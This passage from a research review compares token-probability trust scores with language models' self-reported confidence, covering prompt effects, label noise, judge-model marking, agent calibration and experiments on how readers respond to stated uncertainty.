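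Suppose a model answered "1901" to a prompt that asked for its best guess, as short as possible, and a probability. A researcher can compute the probability of "1901" after that prompt or after the question alone. After the question alone, a chat model would probably start a full sentence, such as "The bridge opened in 1901", so the bare "1901" would get a low probability even if the model would always give that year.

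| Average over 20 combinations | AUROC | ECE | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated probability | 0.702 | 0.433 | – |
| Token score after the question alone | 0.568 | 0.309 | 0.149 |
| Token score after the original prompt | 0.757 | 0.308 | 0.732 |

Self-reports ranked answers better than the token score in the first comparison, by 0.134, and worse in the second, by 0.055. The token score's AUROC was higher after the original prompt in all 20 combinations. The better score differed between the two comparisons in 13 of them, and in 8 of those the confidence intervals supported both results. The same shift appeared in four larger models, including one with 72 billion parameters.

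The average ECE of the token score hardly changed between the two prompts, but only because ECE treats scores that are too low and too high alike. The token score was below the model's accuracy in 18 of the 20 combinations after the question alone, and above it in all 20 after the original prompt. A cut-off of 0.5 would therefore reject most answers after the question alone but accept most of them after the original prompt.

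Kim and Kang added the parts of the original prompt one at a time to find out what improved the ranking. Telling the model to give only a short guess raised the token score's AUROC by 0.109, the largest gain. Also asking for a probability lowered it by 0.002. These results fit the explanation that the token score after a bare question partly measures whether the model would give such a short reply.

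When a system scores its own answers, it makes sense to use the original prompt, because that is the prompt the system answered. With that prompt, token scores modestly outperformed self-reports in Kim and Kang's tests. Kumaran's results also favor token scores for models that answer without a chain of reasoning, but in his reasoning models the token score often did worse.

This also makes the early studies hard to reconcile. Ni and colleagues computed token probabilities after a prompt that asked for a short answer and a statement of certainty, which favours the token score. The twelve studies Kim and Kang reviewed contain 15 separate comparisons, and they clearly state the prompt behind the trust score for only 11. Kim and Kang didn't choose these studies as a representative sample, but readers still have to guess at the set-up to interpret the other four results.

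### Rating a supplied answer

Kim and Kang also changed the answer. They wrote an answer at the start of the model's reply, where its own guess would go, and had the model supply only the probability. They didn't tell the model where the answer came from. When they inserted the model's original answer, its average confidence changed by at most 0.022 in any combination, so the procedure itself has little effect.

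They compared stated confidence in different answers to the same question:

| Comparison | Difference in stated confidence |
|---|---|
| Usual form of a correct answer, minus another accepted form (TriviaQA) | +0.114 |
| Correct answer, minus another model's wrong answer | +0.056 |
| Model's own wrong answer, minus another model's wrong answer | +0.044 |
| Correct answer, minus the model's own wrong answer | −0.008 |

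Changing how a correct answer was written affected confidence about twice as much as replacing it with a plausible wrong one. On TriviaQA, when Kim and Kang wrote the correct answer in its less usual form, it got slightly less confidence than the wrong answer. The models gave absurd answers low confidence, averaging 0.183 for an answer taken from an unrelated question.

When a correct answer was paired with another model's wrong answer to the same question, the correct one got higher confidence in about 32% of pairs, equal confidence in 46%, and lower confidence in 22%. Counting ties as half, the correct answer ranked higher about 55% of the time. This is far below the AUROC of 0.702 for the models' own answers, which compares answers to different questions.

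A likely reason is that stated confidence reflects how hard the question seems more than whether a particular answer is right. The comparison is imperfect because the pairs come mostly from hard questions; the models' own accuracy was only 24% on questions for which another model had given a different wrong answer. Still, someone who asks a model how likely an answer from another source is to be right shouldn't expect the model's stated confidence to be as reliable as it is for its own answers.

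An overconfident model is hard to correct by showing it the right answer, because a model that had answered wrongly gave its own answer and the correct one almost the same probability (last row of the table). The prompt named no author, so the cause may be what the model has learned rather than the favouritism seen in judge models.

### How closely the scores agree

There is no point in collecting both self-reports and trust scores if they measure nearly the same thing. Ni and colleagues compared the token score with the "certain" or "uncertain" label using Spearman's rank correlation, which measures how similarly two sets of scores rank the same answers, on a scale from −1 to 1. The correlation ranged from 0.13 to 0.38 across eight combinations of model and question set, and was 0.22 for GPT-3.5 Turbo on search queries.

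A two-word scale can't produce a correlation of 1 with a continuous score, because many answers tie. If a share $p$ of the answers are labelled "certain", the highest possible value is about

$$\rho_{\max} = \sqrt{3p(1-p)}$$

GPT-3.5 Turbo rated 79% of its answers to search queries as certain, which limited the possible correlation between trust scores and self-reported confidence to about 0.71. The observed correlation of 0.22 is weak even relative to that maximum.

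The correlation looks much stronger after averaging. Ni and colleagues sorted the answers by token score, split them into ten equal groups and compared the group averages. This raised the correlation for GPT-3.5 Turbo on search queries to 0.95. Averaging removes the variation between individual answers, but a user deciding whether to believe one answer still faces it, so the lower correlation across individual answers is the relevant one.

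The relationship between the two scores also depended on the questions. For another version of GPT-3.5, the correlation between group averages was 0.92 on the child questions and 0.12 on the parent questions. A rule for converting one into the other would therefore fail on a new subject.

### Four cases of agreement and disagreement

With a cut-off for each score, every answer falls into one of four cases:

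- *Both are high.* The model says 1901 in every sample and reports 95% confidence. The answer is probably right, but a consistent error looks exactly the same. Only outside evidence or a model with different knowledge could expose it.
- *The trust score is high and the self-report is low.* The model says 1901 every time but reports 40% confidence. It may be generally cautious, or it may have judged a well-learned fact to be doubtful.
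- *The trust score is low and the self-report is high.* The model says 1911 with 95% confidence, then gives other years when asked again. This is usually an overconfident guess. On a question with several correct answers, however, low agreement can be a false alarm.
- *Both are low.* The model gives different years and reports little confidence in any of them. The sensible response is to withhold the answer or look it up.

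Ni and colleagues' totals for GPT-3.5 Turbo put bounds on how accurate the answers are in each case. Out of every 1,000 answers to search queries, about 423 were right and 577 wrong. The model labelled 368 of the right answers and 420 of the wrong ones as certain. The token score was high for 224 of the right answers and 129 of the wrong ones.

The model called some answers certain even though they had a low token score. These included at least 368 − 224 = 144 right answers, and at most 199, because only 199 right answers had a low token score. By the same reasoning, they included between 291 and 420 wrong answers, so their accuracy was between about 25% and 41%. They made up at least 43% of all the answers, so this combination of stated certainty and a low token score was the most common one, or close to it.

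The fourth column of the next table gives these limits for all four cases. The last column gives an estimate of the accuracy, which assumes that the two scores are independent among right answers and among wrong ones.

| Token score | Model says | Estimated share of answers | Possible accuracy | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Certain | 29% | 57% to 100% | 67% |
| High | Uncertain | 6% | 0% to 100% | 46% |
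| Low | Certain | 50% | 25% to 41% | 35% |
| Low | Uncertain | 15% | 0% to 67% | 18% |

When the scores disagree, the token score appears more reliable (46% compared with 35%), but the limits in the second row are too wide to confirm this. The limits do confirm that answers are more likely to be right when both scores are high, since at least 57% of those answers were right, compared with 42% overall.

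The independence assumption probably overstates the accuracy when both scores are high. It implies a correlation of only about 0.05 between the two verdicts, while the measured rank correlation was 0.22. These figures aren't strictly comparable, but the difference is large enough to suggest that the scores tend to be high for the same wrong answers. If this overlap were as large as possible among both right and wrong answers, the accuracy when both scores are high would fall from 67% to 63%, the same as for a high token score alone.

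### Combining the two

On the same estimates, a system that shows only answers with a high token score would show about 35% of all answers, and 63% of those shown would be right. Also requiring the model to say "certain" would raise accuracy slightly, to 67%, but reduce the share of answers shown to 29%.

Ranking the answers by both verdicts would raise the AUROC from 0.65 for the token verdict alone to 0.69, though the overlap between their errors would probably reduce this gain. A self-report on a finer scale could add more information if the model used the scale.

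On all four of its question sets, BSDetector had a higher AUROC than either of the scores it combines. That is better evidence for combining scores than these estimates, but how much it helps will depend on the scores and the model. If one score hardly varies, as when a model reports 95% confidence in nearly everything, averaging it with the other leaves the order of the answers almost unchanged.

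The weights should also change with the model. The Llama results suggest giving self-reports more weight as models grow. Token probabilities also perform poorly after a chain of reasoning, which is another reason to give self-reports more weight. Choosing the weights properly requires graded answers from the same kind of task and under the same prompt.

### Agents that act over many steps

An *agent* is a system in which a language model plans a task and carries it out through a series of actions, such as searching the web or running a program. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), Lin, Lan and colleagues tested the stated confidence of four models on tasks of up to 50 steps. The stated confidence didn't consistently do better than a baseline that used only the step number, a measure of how far the run had progressed.

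Reliable confidence in each step doesn't guarantee reliable confidence in the whole task. Suppose an agent takes ten steps, each with a 90% chance of being right, and reports 90% confidence in each, so its reports on individual steps are perfectly calibrated. If errors occur independently, it completes the task without an error 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35% of the time. But if a misunderstanding at the start spoils every step in 10% of runs and nothing goes wrong in the others, it succeeds 90% of the time.

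The step reports are the same in both situations, so multiplying them gives 35% in both, which is badly wrong in the second. Lin and colleagues found that errors within a run were linked. Each step builds on the agent's earlier work, so a mistake can carry forward.

Lin and colleagues also found that averaging over a whole run can conceal overconfidence near the end. Suppose that at both step 10 and step 40, an agent estimates a 70% chance of completing its task. The task is completed in 80% of the runs that reach step 10, but in only 60% of those that reach step 40. With equal numbers of reports from each step, the average success rate is 70% and the calibration error appears to be zero, even though the agent is overconfident by 10 percentage points at step 40. They therefore measure calibration separately at several checkpoints.

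An alternative is to compare separate runs, which worked better than self-reports in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*. But repeating a 50-step task takes far more computation than repeating a short answer, and some actions, such as sending an email or paying an invoice, can't safely be repeated. An operator would have to do the repeat runs in a simulation or compare the agent's proposed next actions before any of them takes effect.

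An agent can also fail because a search returns an outdated page or a tool gives a faulty result. The model's confidence in its own reasoning can't measure the reliability of those sources. If every run uses the same faulty tool, the runs will agree on the wrong result.

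## Agreement with human judgement

Papers on trust scores often report agreement with "human judgement", but people judge different things in different studies. Annotators may mark each answer right or wrong, experts may rate its quality, or ordinary readers may say how much they believe it. A score can agree closely with one of these groups and hardly at all with another.

### Labels, ratings and trust

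A *correctness label* is a judgement of whether an answer is true, made by someone with more help than an ordinary user. Zheng and colleagues' annotators had reference answers and could search the web, so TrustScore's correlations with their labels show how well it reflects whether answers are true, as far as the annotators could tell.

An *expert rating* grades an answer on a scale and often covers several qualities. A doctor who gives an answer 2 out of 5 may have found a false statement, or a dangerous omission in an answer whose statements are all true. A trust score built to detect falsehood should miss the omission, which will lower its correlation with the ratings. Experts don't always give ratings, however, and Krumdick and colleagues' finance analysts labelled answers as correct or incorrect.

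*Reader trust* is the probability that someone gives to an answer being right after reading only what the model wrote. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) gives a made-up example in which reader trust is far from both the model's token score and the truth. A model chooses option C on a multiple-choice question, gives it a probability of 0.46, and writes an explanation for it. A reader who sees the explanation but not the probability is 95% sure that C is right, but the correct option is A. The token score is below one half, which agrees with the label "wrong", but it is 49 percentage points below the reader's estimate. A researcher who tested the score against reader trust would therefore count this answer as a failure of the score, although the reader made the mistake.

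Expert time is scarce, so studies with expert ratings tend to be small and their correlations imprecise. If experts rate 24 answers and a score correlates with their ratings at 0.41, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.01 to 0.70, so the score could be nearly useless or very good. With 100 answers and the same correlation, the interval would still run from 0.23 to 0.56. Few studies seem to have had experts rate answers for which the model also stated its confidence, so there is little evidence on how self-reported confidence compares with expert judgement.

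### How label errors limit the result

Even a perfect trust score can't agree perfectly with imperfect labels. Suppose two annotators are equally accurate, pass the same share of answers and make their mistakes independently. The highest correlation that a perfect score can reach with one annotator's labels is then

$$r_{\max} = \sqrt{\kappa}$$

where $\kappa$ is the kappa between the two annotators. Zheng and colleagues' annotators had a kappa of 0.89 on their pilot set, which gives a limit of 0.94. With perfect labels, the choice test's best correlation would therefore have risen only from 0.353 to about 0.37. Annotator disagreement doesn't explain why it was so low.

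Kappa can't reveal mistakes that the annotators share. If both rely on a reference answer that gives the wrong year for the bridge, they will agree and both be wrong, so it helps to let annotators search for themselves.

AUROC has a similar limit. Let $\alpha$ be the share of wrong answers among those labelled right, and $\beta$ the share of right answers among those labelled wrong. If the labelling errors have nothing to do with the score, then

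$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{measured}} - \tfrac{1}{2} = (1-\alpha-\beta)\left(\text{AUROC}_{\text{true}} - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

With $\alpha = 0.05$ and $\beta = 0.10$, a detector with a true AUROC of 0.80 has a measured AUROC of 0.755. Every detector's AUROC shrinks towards 0.5 by the same factor, which fits Santilli and colleagues' proof that such errors do not favour any method.

### Replacing word overlap

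The human study in *The Illusion of Progress* can be used to quantify these limits. Three annotators marked 200 of Mistral-7B's answers and agreed with a kappa of 0.799. The paper reports the precision, recall and kappa of ROUGE-L labels and of its judge model, GPT-4o-mini, against the human verdicts. The counts below reproduce all of those figures.

| | 130 answers that humans called right | 70 answers that humans called wrong |
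|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L also calls them wrong | 100 | 67 |
| The judge model also calls them wrong | 24 | 67 |

Both methods catch 67 of the 70 wrong answers. The difference is in the right answers, of which ROUGE-L rejects more than three quarters. (One passage in the paper says that ROUGE-L has high precision and misses many errors, but its own results show the opposite.)

By the formula above, a perfect detector would get an AUROC of 0.85 on these 200 answers with the judge's labels, and only 0.66 with ROUGE-L's. The limits should be less severe on an ordinary sample, with fewer disputed answers, but the comparison shows that a detector can get a mediocre score because of the labels used to evaluate it.

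Detectors can also appear more accurate than they are. The paper re-tested six of them on three question sets, and the next table gives the average AUROC for four. EigenScore measures how much the model's activations vary across repeated answers, and eRank estimates how many independent dimensions the activations occupy.

| Average AUROC | Llama-3.1-8B, ROUGE-L labels | Llama-3.1-8B, judge labels | Mistral-7B, ROUGE-L labels | Mistral-7B, judge labels |
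|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.715 | 0.725 | 0.737 | 0.570 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.751 | 0.760 | 0.782 | 0.712 |
| EigenScore | 0.763 | 0.686 | 0.817 | 0.656 |
| eRank | 0.765 | 0.638 | 0.765 | 0.611 |

The drop highlighted in the paper, for perplexity on one question set, is not typical. Averaged over the question sets, the changes for all six detectors range from a gain of 0.07 to a loss of 0.17, and the scores for perplexity and semantic entropy hardly change for Llama. The top-ranked detector changes more consistently. It is eRank for Llama and EigenScore for Mistral with ROUGE-L labels, but semantic entropy for both models with the judge's labels.

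Putting five solved examples in the prompt reduced some of these differences, probably because the models then gave short answers that resembled the references. For Llama, eRank's drop shrank from 0.127 to 0.029. For Mistral, perplexity's performance still fell from 0.806 to 0.645, so better labels are needed even with a better prompt.

These re-tests used the 200 human-marked answers only to check the judge, GPT-4o-mini, which then labelled the thousands of answers used to compare the detectors. The conclusion that older tests overstated how well some detectors work therefore depends on the accuracy of GPT-4o-mini's labels.

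### Judge models as markers

GPT-4o-mini's kappa with the human verdicts was 0.723, not far below the 0.799 among the humans. Most of its mistakes were too strict: it rejected 24 right answers and accepted only 3 wrong ones, whereas judges without a reference answer usually err by being too generous. OpenHalDet's labels come from the same model, so they may also be too strict, although OpenHalDet used a different prompt and different questions.

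Marking is easier when answers are very short. Steyvers and colleagues had GPT-4o compare answers to 336 trivia questions with the reference answers, and people marked the same answers. The questions came from a larger set in which the median answer was two words long. GPT-4o and the people agreed on 97% of the answers. The model that answered the questions was right 63% of the time, so the kappa was about 0.94 if GPT-4o and the people marked about the same share of answers correct.

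A judge can do nearly as well as a person when it has a reference answer, a short reply to mark and a clear instruction. Its labels get worse if any of these is missing. Krumdick and colleagues showed this for the reference answer, and Valjakka and colleagues for the instruction. Anyone who replaces human markers with a judge should have people check a sample of its verdicts on the same kind of question, especially when the answers are long.

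### What readers believe

Annotators with reference answers can tell researchers whether a score works, but most readers have only the model's reply. Steyvers and colleagues measured how well readers can judge an answer from the reply alone, in a study published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* (UC Irvine, 2025).

The 301 participants were native English speakers in the United States. Each saw 40 questions with a model's answers and explanations, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. They never saw a confidence number. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, an older Google model, had answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, and GPT-4o-mini, which the paper mostly calls GPT-4o, had answered trivia questions. The token score used for comparison was the probability of the chosen option for the multiple-choice questions and P(True) for the trivia.

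| AUROC | GPT-3.5, multiple choice | PaLM 2, multiple choice | GPT-4o-mini, trivia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token score | 0.751 | 0.746 | 0.781 |
| Readers, ordinary explanations | 0.589 | 0.602 | 0.592 |

Readers did only slightly better than chance at judging which answers were right, while the models' token scores were much more informative. Steyvers and colleagues call this difference the *discrimination gap*. Readers' estimates were also less well calibrated than the token scores, which they call the *calibration gap*. On the multiple-choice questions, this was mainly because readers were too confident in the models.

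Two features of the design probably widen the discrimination gap. The researchers chose questions whose token scores were spread fairly evenly from low to high, and a score usually separates answers better when it varies more. On an ordinary set of questions, where a model is confident most of the time, the token score's AUROC might well be lower. The paper's formula for AUROC also gives no credit for ties. If the program followed it exactly, the AUROC would be too low for readers who gave many answers the same percentage.

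Readers who considered themselves knowledgeable about a subject did not clearly do better than other readers. For GPT-3.5's answers, their AUROC was 0.600, compared with 0.579 for the others, and the calibration errors were almost identical (0.289 and 0.292). Readers rated their own knowledge, so the result doesn't show how real experts would do.

### Length and wording

In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues changed the explanations while keeping the answers the same. Each response began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and had a long explanation, a short one or none. For GPT-3.5, the median length was 115 words for the long versions and 34 for the short ones. The version with only the answer and the statement of certainty had about 9 words.

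Readers' confidence in an answer depended strongly on its wording. For all three models, they were least confident in answers that began "I am not sure" and most confident in those that began "I am sure".

Participants also trusted longer explanations more, but these did not help them spot errors. Their AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, a difference that could be noise. Both values are low partly because the researchers assigned the wording without regard to the model's token score, so "I am sure" was as likely to introduce a doubtful answer as a reliable one.

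Steyvers and colleagues then estimated what would happen if the wording did match the token score. They chose two cut-offs on the score to separate "not sure", "somewhat sure" and "sure", and kept only the ratings from trials where the wording the reader saw happened to match. In these trials, readers' confidence was better calibrated than with the ordinary explanations and more accurately separated right answers from wrong ones.

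This is good evidence that readers can use a trust score when a model puts it into words. The size of the benefit in practice is less clear, because no participant used a system whose wording always matched its score. People who used one for a week might learn that "I am not sure" is a reliable warning and pay more attention to it. The researchers also optimized the cut-offs on the same experiment, although they report that the results didn't depend much on the exact values.

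### Whether decisions improve

Judging confidence better did not lead participants to make better decisions. On the multiple-choice questions, they also gave their own answers after seeing the model's, and these answers were no more accurate when the wording matched the token score.

The made-up example with option C helps explain why. If C has a probability of only 0.46, the other three options share the remaining 0.54, or 0.18 each on average, so a reader who knows C's probability but nothing else about the subject should still choose C. Participants chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions.

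A low trust score is therefore most useful to a reader who has an alternative, such as looking the answer up, asking a colleague or leaving the question open. None of these options were available in the experiment, so it couldn't measure that benefit.

People can also do worse than the model even when they follow it most of the time. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), participants answered questions alone, then again after interacting with a language model. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but the model's own accuracy was 75%, so they would have done better to accept its answer every time. The average probability they gave to the model's answer rose from 0.53 to 0.81. This is only a little above the model's real accuracy, so their main difficulty was telling which of its answers to reject. The reported results don't involve a displayed trust score.

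Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, tested warnings more directly. In their task, a person describes a puzzle piece, and an AI model that can see the pieces chooses one and places it. The person can't see the model's board. A description such as "the pink piece" may fit several pieces, so the model often chooses the wrong one.

The models' self-reported probabilities for the candidate pieces were somewhat informative about their errors, with an AUROC of 0.65 and a calibration error of 0.15. The token probabilities of the chosen action averaged 0.97, although only 53% of the choices were right. But the models rarely told the person they were uncertain, asking for clarification on between 3.5% and 16.7% of instructions, depending on the model.

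The researchers showed recordings of these exchanges to 210 people, who judged whether the model had chosen the right piece and said what they would do next.

- With the model's original messages, people accepted 78% of the wrong moves, and their AUROC was 0.50, exactly chance.
- When the message described the chosen piece precisely and also expressed uncertainty on moves that the researchers knew to be wrong, people accepted 36% of the wrong moves and 74% of the right ones.
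- When the model's own stated probabilities determined where the expressions of uncertainty went, people deferred to them but made no better decisions.

Suppose half the moves are right. Out of every 100 moves, people shown well-placed warnings would accept 37 right ones and 18 wrong ones, so about a third of the accepted moves would be wrong. With the original messages, people couldn't tell right moves from wrong ones, so about half of the moves they accepted would be wrong. The warnings are a large improvement, but placing them well required someone who already knew which moves were wrong.

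The realistic warnings failed because the measure behind them, the entropy of the stated probabilities, had an AUROC of only about 0.55 for detecting errors. Several of the trust scores compared on question answering reach 0.7 or more, so they may not fail the same way. Still, the result shows that a weak score can do harm, since people may reject a correct move when they see a warning on it. The test was exploratory, and participants watched recordings instead of working with the model.

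Earlier experiments reviewed by Poelitz and colleagues mostly fit this pattern. Zhang and colleagues found that people accepted more recommendations with high confidence scores than with low ones, but their decisions didn't improve because they struggled with the same cases as the AI. Kim and colleagues found that people accepted fewer answers when the system used phrases such as "I'm not sure", but were no more accurate.

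The level of detail doesn't seem to matter much either. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) showed people uncertainty for single tokens, for relations within the answer or for the whole answer, and compared these displays with a baseline. Average confidence in the model's answers did not differ significantly across the four conditions, ranging from 3.44 to 3.62 on a five-point scale. People were more confident in right answers than in wrong ones, but none of the displays significantly widened that gap. The token display did make people more confident in their own final answers than the relation display did, but this is an advantage only if those answers are also better.

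People may respond to consistency in the same way. In a follow-up analysis in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025), participants answered questions with help from a system called Theta. Theta's consistency affected all the secondary measures of how much they relied on it, but not the accuracy of their answers. Readers may therefore easily accept agreement among sampled answers as a sign of reliability, even when the model is consistently wrong.

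Some studies of user trust don't measure the quality of people's decisions. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) tested messages about the risks of asking language models health questions. It measured people's trust and how certain they were about when to use a model, not whether they relied on it in the right cases. Participants saw the messages only once, whereas someone who uses a model every day sometimes finds out that it was wrong. That experience could matter more than any displayed number. In another experiment that Poelitz and colleagues review, Rechkemmer and Yin found that a model's observed accuracy had a stronger effect than its stated confidence on whether people accepted its answers.
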